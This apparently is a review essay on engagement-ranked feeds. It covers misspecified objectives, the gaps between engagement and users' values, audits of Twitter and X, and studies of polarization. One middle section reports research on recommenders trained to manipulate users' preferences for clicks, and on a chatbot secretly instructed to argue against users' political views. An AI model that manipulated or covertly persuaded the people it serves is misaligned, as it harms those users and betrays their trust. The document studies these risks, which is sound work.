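Their example is a recommender whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but whose objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, the total rises until all four attributes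 equal 5, which gives 20, the highest possible total. Shifting more resources still improves the objective, but the total falls. If the attributes can't go below zero, the optimizer ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens for any objective that leaves an attribute out. Optimization eventually pushes the principal's utility below whatever level one cares to name, under these conditions:

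- Attributes compete for limited resources, so that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.
- The optimizer pushes the objective all the way to its limit.
- Nobody ever changes the objective.

Feeds meet these conditions only in part. Screen space is limited, but a user who is having a bad time can close the app. That caps the user's losses, but not those of a community that has to live with the results. Platforms also seem to be some way from the limit, and they change their objectives often, as X does with its weights.

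That last difference matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a principal who keeps revising the objective can guarantee steady improvement. This requires each new version to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, the optimizer to waste no resources, and the world to change little between revisions. But the principal in their model can see how every attribute is doing. They describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, so a platform might revise its formula every week and still not know that well-being was falling.

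They also call recommenders perhaps the clearest demonstration that misspecified objectives cause harm. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes an idealized optimizer and doesn't estimate the loss from any real feed.

### Can users train the feed?

People who know that a feed learns from their behavior can try to teach it their preferences. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asked when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's deliberative system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive system 1 decides for how long. Some items are more tempting and hold everyone for longer, while others are more rewarding to this user. The algorithm maximizes engagement, and many other users truly prefer the tempting items.

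Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. To teach the app, this person has to refuse the singer's songs when they come up, and so gives up whatever pleasure those would have brought. In the hardest case, when other users' tastes dominate the algorithm's guesses, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks ahead further than

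r_b / (r_b − r_a)

recommendations, where r_b is the reward from the better item and r_a the reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9, it is 10. Someone with a shorter horizon takes the tempting item every time, and the algorithm learns to supply more of the same.

The burden is greatest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when a wrong recommendation harms the user least. If the tempting item is worth only 2, almost anyone is better off refusing it.

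A button for showing disinterest, such as X's "not interested" option, helps even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose tempting items hold people twice as long as the better ones, the rewards are 10 and 8, and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1. The button then reduces the required horizon from 5 to 3.5. The model assumes that users know which items are good for them, and someone who is still finding that out would have a harder time.

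In all of these models, engagement can differ from what users value, but none of them shows how much the two differ on a real platform. To estimate that, researchers have to ask users about the posts they get.

### An audit of Twitter

The most direct test is by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand.

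Someone might see a lot of angry tweets simply because they follow angry people. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one accounts for this.

The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time. Partisanship was higher by 0.24 standard deviations, as was hostility toward the reader's political opponents, which Milli and colleagues call out-group animosity. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed out-group animosity, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the chronological feed.

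The ranked tweets made readers feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and worse about their political opponents (0.17), though whether these feelings last is a separate question. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms keep the version of a feed that brings people back. Readers did report slightly more happiness (0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

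The results on whether users wanted to see the tweets were more mixed than the results on anger. Users rated ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological ones overall, but 0.18 lower when the tweets were political. Under the same bell-curve assumption, they would prefer a random ranked tweet to a random chronological one about 52 percent of the time, but only about 45 percent if both were political. Since the overall figure includes political tweets, the algorithm probably did somewhat better than +0.06 on everything else.

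A gain of 0.06 is tiny for a system that selects so strongly. In the favorable case of the value-and-temptation model, where V and T are unrelated and vary equally, showing the top 1 percent of a pool should raise value by about 1.9 standard deviations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because users had already chosen the accounts in the chronological feed, so Twitter's algorithm had to improve on a good selection, and because a question with three possible answers is a coarse measure of value. Even so, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's internal tests, while users reported getting hardly any more value from it.

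Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person by re-ranking the roughly twenty tweets according to what that person had said about them. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was less partisan and less hostile, and it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

This feed reduced partisanship and hostility mostly by favoring the reader's own side. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two parties were not significantly different from those after Twitter's own ranking. If V means what people say they want, which includes not hearing from their opponents, this feed serves V better by construction.

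This may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile to the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be happy to read.

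The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit covered only one site during two weeks in 2023. More recent work suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Twitter. Northwestern University (2026) reported on an eight-week experiment with 2,000 politically affiliated users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to diversify what they saw. Users of the last two feeds had a positive experience and saw less contentious content than users of the engagement-based feed.

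### Likes and replies carry different information

Treating all engagement alike may hide why feeds conflict with users' values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. When X's algorithm selected from those same posts, the values it amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

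To explain this, the researchers looked at how people engaged. Likes and reposts correlated with how well a post matched the user's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People seem to like posts they agree with and reply to posts they disagree with. Since X weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes, the algorithm may have learned mostly from arguments.

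If so, engagement data contains a good deal of information about what users value, and the weighting loses some of it. Cutting the weight on replies, as X has since done, might narrow the gap. But Epstein and colleagues analyzed only 961 acts of engagement from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8 percent) were replies, a very small number to base the explanation on, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

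The gap also differed by party. The correlation between users' values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. People also don't necessarily want to read about the values they hold. For example, a nurse who cares deeply about helping others may use X to follow football.

### What people say about sensitive posts

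Surveys are also an imperfect measure of what users value. Platforms have surveyed users about what Cunningham calls "sensitive" content, which includes nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and very partisan politics. They hoped the results would give them a reason to show less of it, but users often expressed fairly positive attitudes toward it.

Questions about quality didn't work much better. In Cunningham's experience, answers to questions such as "was this worth your time?" mostly follow engagement and often conflict with objective measures of quality. People frequently rate misinformation as informative. Some platforms have tested several wordings and settled on questions like "is this good for the world?" because the answers best matched their own view of what was harmful, so those answers partly reflect the platform's opinion.

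Cunningham summarizes how these measures are related in a table of plus and minus signs. Engagement goes up with users' survey answers and with sensitivity, and goes down with objective quality. Survey answers and quality are unrelated. In the value-and-temptation model, the covariance of V and E is therefore positive if V is what users say they want, and negative if V is what a fact-checker would approve of. The signs are an insider's judgment from many experiments that outsiders can't inspect, so they are weaker evidence than published estimates.

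This can be consistent with the Twitter audit, in which users wanted the ranked political tweets less. Users can like sensitive posts in general and still think their feed contains too many angry ones. The two findings also cover different content, since Cunningham's category includes swearing and nudity as well as political hostility.

### Hiding toxic posts

If toxic posts increase engagement by tempting people, removing them should reduce engagement without making users worse off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on engagement by having 742 people install a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. It scored each post and comment and hid those that an estimated three in ten people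 or more would call toxic. This removed about 7 percent of what the group would have seen and made the rest of their feed 73 percent less toxic, on average, than the control group's.

People then used the sites less. A combined index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but time on Facebook fell by 9.2 percent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27 percent fewer ads there. They spent some of the freed time on other sites such as Reddit. The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter.

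Cunningham had doubts about an early version of this study, in which hiding the most toxic 7 percent of Facebook content reduced the amount people consumed there by 20 percent. For that to happen, people would have had to skip more than one additional post for every post the extension hid. Cunningham found this effect implausibly large, thought the effects over time looked very weak, and had trouble following the argument that dropouts weren't responsible.

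The 2025 version addresses the point about dropouts fairly well. Only 10.6 percent of participants left during the six weeks, the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither time spent nor exposure to toxicity beforehand predicted who would leave. The size of the effect on Facebook is still a little surprising but possible, since hiding one toxic comment might prevent a whole exchange of replies.

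A different objection is that removing any part of a feed selected for engagement, toxic or not, should make the feed less engaging. The researchers respond that an earlier experiment reduced like-minded content on Facebook without reducing the time users spent there. This partly answers the objection, but hiding a random 7 percent of posts from a third group would have been a cleaner test.

To find out whether people were worse off, the team ran a survey experiment with another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18 percent) more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. There was no such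 difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than a clean version.

This partly reconciles Cunningham's experience with the audit. The labels "toxic" and "sensitive" each cover posts that people enjoy and posts that they dislike but can't ignore. However, the evidence on payment is weak. In their paper's abstract, revised in May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the effects on engagement and curiosity but don't mention welfare.

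### How large is the gap, and for which content?

For most posts, the evidence suggests that people value what engagement ranking shows them about as much as what a chronological feed shows them, or slightly more. That is a small gain at most for so much computation and data, but it isn't harm. The clearest exception is political content, where Twitter's ranking selected tweets that users wanted less than the ones it passed over. Even there, the difference was modest for any one tweet, at 0.18 standard deviations. Hateful posts are probably another exception, but posts that are merely crude probably aren't.

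The gap between engagement and value is harder to measure for false or misleading claims. A reader who believes a false story may rate it as informative, in which case a survey will show no gap. The gap would be large under Vendrov and Nixon's standard, which is what users would want with more information and more time to think. No study has measured value in that sense on a working feed. Doing so would be difficult because researchers would have to inform people about each post before asking whether they wanted it.

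Ratings of single posts also can't be used to determine whether people benefit from the extra time they spend because of the ranking. If the average post is worth about the same in either feed, a longer session is good for someone who would otherwise have been bored at a bus stop but bad for someone who would otherwise have been asleep. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference is W, the value of doing something else, which a platform has no record of.

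## Do recommenders learn to change the people they serve?

The studies in the previous section compared feeds with what users already valued. But tastes change, and a feed may be one cause. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender shows.

The best-known claim about such shifts is in *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk. Russell writes that for an algorithm designed to maximize clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to find items the user likes to click on. He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so algorithms push users toward the extremes, and that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism. In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff quoted this passage in a post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are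 changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) and asked whether anyone could support it.

Russell's claim has four parts:

1. Changing users' preferences would raise the system's score.
2. The method that trains or selects the system can find this out.
3. The system has enough influence over people to do it.
4. Systems already in use have done it.

### What a feed could gain

A recommender that maximizes clicks can have an incentive to change its users' tastes. Suppose Ana clicks on 20 percent of the posts she sees, whether they are about politics, sport or cooking. Ben clicks on 50 percent of posts about politics and 5 percent of posts about sport or cooking. If a feed showed equal numbers of posts on each topic, both would click on 20 percent of them. A recommender that knows their tastes can raise Ben's rate to 50 percent by showing him only politics, but it can't raise Ana's. Turning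 Ana into someone like Ben would let it multiply her clicks by 2.5.

The incentive isn't specific to extremism, because the numbers would be the same if Ben's passion were cooking. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes might bring in more engagement than others: the platform may have more content to suit them, or people who have them may react more strongly. Both could be true of extreme politics, but Russell's passage includes no measurements.

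Predictability alone is also worth nothing to a feed that maximizes clicks. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

### Why the training method matters

Suppose a post on Monday makes a user fonder of boxing, which makes the user's clicks on Friday easier to predict. When engineers train a click-prediction model on Monday's record, only the error in Monday's prediction counts. Training therefore doesn't favor behavior that makes later clicks easier to predict. Engineers call a system like this *myopic*.

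Reinforcement learning over a long horizon does credit a recommendation for later clicks. If a post shown on Monday leads to more clicks on Friday, the total reward rises, whether the user learned something useful, had a good time or came to want different things.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested in simulation whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change people's opinions. The recommender showed each user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Based on studies of social media, the researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people keener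 on their own side.

With left-wing users, the system spent about the first quarter of the session working out which side they were on. For the next quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. This strategy can increase total clicks. For example, if eight right-wing articles raised the chance of a click on a left-wing one from 40 percent to the simulation's ceiling of 75 percent, the system would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks and then gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 in the second half of the session. A myopic system would never start this strategy, because each right-wing article immediately reduces expected clicks by 0.3.

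The strategy works only because of what the researchers assumed about opposing articles, and five invented users can't show how real people respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition is more useful. A system *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. By this test, a system that shows extreme posts simply because people click on them doesn't exploit user tampering, even if the posts change people.

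Long-horizon training still seems uncommon in the largest feeds. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the switch from supervised learning as "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that no known reinforcement learning system both targets long-term return visits and solves the problems of doing so at Pinterest's scale.

### Selection without a plan

Long A/B tests can also reward long-run effects, since staff keep whichever version did best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a version of this process that runs entirely on a computer. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A feed could cause one by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. The shift can also be good, as when a system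 that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the system's performance. They call it *revealed* if the learner would tend to pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In these terms, next-click training hides the incentive to change users, but the incentive is still present.

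One of their tests is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If the program defects, it gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so always defecting averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. A myopic learner should defect, and ordinary myopic learners nearly always did.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring, making small random changes to the copies' settings. Cooperation became common, even though each learner still trained only on the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection time, so they were copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection both increased the effect.

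The team also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic. Selecting among 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only after accuracy passed 60 percent, and below that level selection caused less change than ordinary training. Because the researchers built drift in users' interests into every version, the experiment shows only that selection can amplify it.

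A/B testing is a similar but much weaker form of selection, since staff compare fewer versions, less often. Its effect also depends heavily on how long each user stays with one version. Krueger and colleagues found that rotating learners among several copies of the game nearly eliminated the cooperation, because each learner's cooperation then benefited the next one to arrive. A platform that draws fresh random groups for every short test may accidentally get the same protection, because if one version makes people more predictable, every later version tested on them benefits equally. A test that keeps the same people on the same version for three months lacks this protection. Rotation failed in the toy recommender, however, so a platform couldn't rely on it.

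### Estimating a shift before it happens

Before releasing a new ranker, a company would ideally find out how it changes people. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating this from platforms' existing records of what each user saw and chose.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues infer them from choices, assuming that the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it fits the user's current preferences. They train a neural network on past sessions to estimate those preferences at each step, so that the estimates predict the choices people made. To forecast the effect of a new ranker, they start from a user's history, let the new ranker pick some items, simulate the user's choice, add it to the history and repeat.

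It is harder to say which changes are bad, because people's tastes change anyway. The researchers define two "safe" paths and penalize a ranker for moving users away from them. On one path, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. On the other, they develop as they would if the feed picked items at random, which is a rough substitute for life without a recommender. The ranker then maximizes a sum of three terms:

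engagement judged by the user's current preferences + engagement with the same items judged by the initial preferences + engagement with the same items judged by the random-feed preferences

If a ranker turns a jazz fan into a boxing fan and then recommends boxing, it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. The penalty discourages such shifts but doesn't rule them out.

The table gives the results for simulated users.

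| Ranker | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced 31 percent more engagement than the myopic ranker, but through items that would have been worthless to users with their initial tastes. The penalty fixed this and cut engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. The myopic ranker also moved users toward the same tastes as the long-horizon one, though less strongly, so hiding the incentive to change users doesn't prevent their tastes from shifting.

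The researchers used a simulation because checking their estimates required users whose true preferences they knew. They designed it so that rankers trained over a long horizon would learn to manipulate users. The simulated users chose less randomly when their tastes were at either of two points in the possible range, so a ranker could score higher by moving them there. The forecasts ordered the rankers correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's total score, forecasting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

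### How much can recommendations change people?

Recommendations affect what people choose. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films. The researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site ranked as most suitable for each user into three groups. Users went on to watch 3.0 percent of the films the site recommended to them, 1.4 percent of those the researchers only asked them about, and 1.2 percent of the rest.

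Much of this effect came from information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. Someone who learns they would enjoy a film makes a different choice without any change in taste.

There is less evidence about changes in tastes themselves. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a six-week experiment in which Liang and Willemsen nudged Spotify users to explore more music. The extra exploration faded over time, but some change in users' profiles remained. Similarly, people in an experiment on X kept following accounts that its algorithm had suggested.

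The best measurement of slow, hidden influence comes from a chatbot experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

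Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that hidden persuasion changed support by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the low estimate, which rises only to 0.068 after adjusting for the people the hidden arguments never reached. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.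 The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users who got the hidden arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that optimized for retention would have some reason to stop including such arguments.

A feed has advantages that this chatbot lacked. It chooses the subject, while the chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up something relevant and averaged two or three conversations about basic income per person in eight weeks. If someone sees 200 posts a day and one in a hundred is about basic income, they see 112 posts about it over the same period. The posts come from friends, celebrities and strangers, so users have less reason to suspect the platform of arguing with them. A ranker also keeps adjusting to each person's reactions, and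 people use feeds for years.

In other respects the chatbot had the easier job. Its goal was to move people in a particular direction, and it could fit its argument to the conversation. A ranker like X's isn't aiming for any particular opinion on basic income, and it can only choose among posts that other people have written. The experiment is good evidence that a few hidden nudges do very little, but it puts only a loose bound on the effect a feed might have with thousands of posts.

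### Have feeds in use done it?

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would make people more predictable, as Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems do, because this is hard to achieve. The benefit to the system would probably be too small to distinguish from random variation, or tiny compared with the benefit of showing people what they already want to click. Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can lead to many predictable clicks, even if that person would always have liked the channel.

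The replies offered arguments but no direct evidence. One commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to manage its notifications, which could in theory create the incentive. Another, nora, thought preferences are probably malleable enough and algorithms strong enough for Russell's argument to work. Ozzie Gooen argued that news channels change their viewers, so an algorithm that sends people to such channels will change them too. Gooen also questioned whether anyone can separate preferences from information, asking whether people disagree about abortion because they have different preferences or different information.

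The strongest challenge to Russell came from reallyeli, who suggested a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political posts, so the algorithm shows them more of these posts, which make them more extreme. When SamClarke asked what it would mean for a model to do this "intentionally", reallyeli proposed asking instead whether training would still select the same model if extreme posts did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because such posts get clicks immediately. Kasirzadeh and Evans later based their definition of exploitation on much the same question.

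The process reallyeli described is an ordinary feedback loop between taste and exposure, and the change in the user is a by-product. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, the feed never gives up a click now to gain more later. Both processes could leave the user equally badly off, but the remedies differ. Making the system myopic removes the incentive to manipulate people but doesn't stop the feedback loop.

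Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divided the loop into three links. What people engage with affects what the feed shows, what the feed shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They concluded that each link probably exists, though often weakly and only in some contexts, and they knew of no study that had demonstrated the whole loop with real users. Researchers have often used bots, which get more partisan videos after watching partisan videos. But a bot doesn't get bored or change its mind, so these studies can exaggerate what happens to people.

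A loop with weak links barely amplifies a change. Suppose the loop has three links, and one unit of change at each causes 0.3 units at the next. A full trip around the loop then adds 0.3³ = 0.027 units, and after endless trips the total is 1/(1 − 0.027), less than 3 percent above the original change. If each link passes on 0.8 units, the total more than doubles. This calculation assumes that a given mix of posts moves people once and then has no further effect. Stray and colleagues suggest that effects might build up over long exposure, or be large for a few people and negligible for the rest. Measuring average effects over a few weeks would miss both.

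Narrowing isn't always unwelcome, either. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites a 2014 study in which Nguyen and colleagues reported that people who received film recommendations got a narrower range of them over time, and that those who followed the recommendations had a good experience.

More recent evidence from real users shows part of the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which nobody had planned. But the lasting change was in the recommender's data about its users, and their tastes may have stayed the same. The researchers suggest that such campaigns could help platforms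 discover users' existing preferences.

Results from long-horizon systems also give some idea of how much a platform has gained by changing its users. In November and December 2024, Kuaishou tested a system trained to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between viewers and authors on 20 percent of its short-video users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. Kuaishou considers these gains valuable because it has so many users. But if the system was changing people's tastes to its advantage, the advantage over two months was probably no larger than these gains. The test could have missed a slower change, or a large change in a small number of people.

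Russell's claim about feeds already in use therefore lacks direct support, although ordinary feedback loops probably do change some people. Freitas-Groff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become easier to predict. This test, reallyeli objected, wouldn't show why training had favored the system. reallyeli suggested instead offering an algorithm two posts, one that gets more clicks and one that gets fewer but polarizes the people who click. An algorithm that repeatedly chose the polarizing post would be good evidence for Russell's claim. Freitas-Groff expected no effect, and thought a null result would be interesting only if it came from a platform's own algorithm with as much data as it normally uses.

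## Do engagement-ranked feeds polarize people?

Even if feeds don't push people toward political extremes the way Russell described, they could still polarize them by regularly showing them posts that attack the other side.

Most experiments on this question measure *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. They usually use a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. Some experiments also ask about policies and events in the news, and opinions on those can shift while feelings about the parties stay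 the same.

### Taking the ranking away

The largest tests came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication, but it helped shape the questions. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

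The best-known of these studies, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

The chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on the apps and changed what they saw. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Users also saw more political posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. None of this significantly changed users' affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

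Some of these changes may have offset each other. Seeing fewer insults might warm people toward the other party, while seeing more politics might cool them. The result applies to the changes combined, so it doesn't rule out an effect from any one of them.

Two other studies in the project made smaller changes to users' feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization did not change significantly, but they knew less about the news. Guess explained to Princeton SPIA that reshares spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

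*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of echo chambers, where people mostly hear from their own side. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics and, for the treatment group, ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed. Among the 23,377 participants, this cut the share of like-minded content from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

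Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on how closely people's votes and views of the candidates followed their ideology, was 0.056 standard deviations toward more consistency, but it wasn't statistically significant. When people in the treatment group did see like-minded posts, they were more likely than the control group to react to them.

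The effects may be weak partly because politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9 percent of the feed and news 6.7 percent. The average participant saw 267 items on a typical day, so even a drastic change to the ranking may affect only a few dozen political posts a day. People also hear about politics from television and their families.

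In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as part of a growing body of research and wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The researchers made narrower claims. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the academics, said the studies apply only to the algorithms as they were in the fall of 2020. He and the other researchers added that increasing people's exposure to some kinds of content could have a stronger effect than reducing it.

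### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Facebook's ranking was also unusual that fall because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, many of them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that these changes overlapped with the chronological feed experiment and that the paper on the experiment hadn't reported them.

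A leaked congressional memo describes 12 of the 63 "break glass" measures. Jackson, who helped write the memo, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) that Facebook demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud until November 30. It also demoted posts that its software flagged as possible hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the estimated probability, and reversed this in early December. The control group's feed therefore changed at least twice during the experiment.

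Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, the ranked feed would normally have had about 78 (59 / 0.76), and ranking would have cut untrustworthy content by 22 percent instead of 41. This correction is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and because a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes.

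Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper did warn that the results might have been different with another ranking system.

Despite the criticism, the experiment is still a randomized comparison of a chronological feed with Facebook's feed at the time, which combined engagement ranking with emergency rules against inflammatory political content. If ordinary engagement ranking polarizes people, a test against this milder version could easily miss that effect.

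### Changing how much hostility people see

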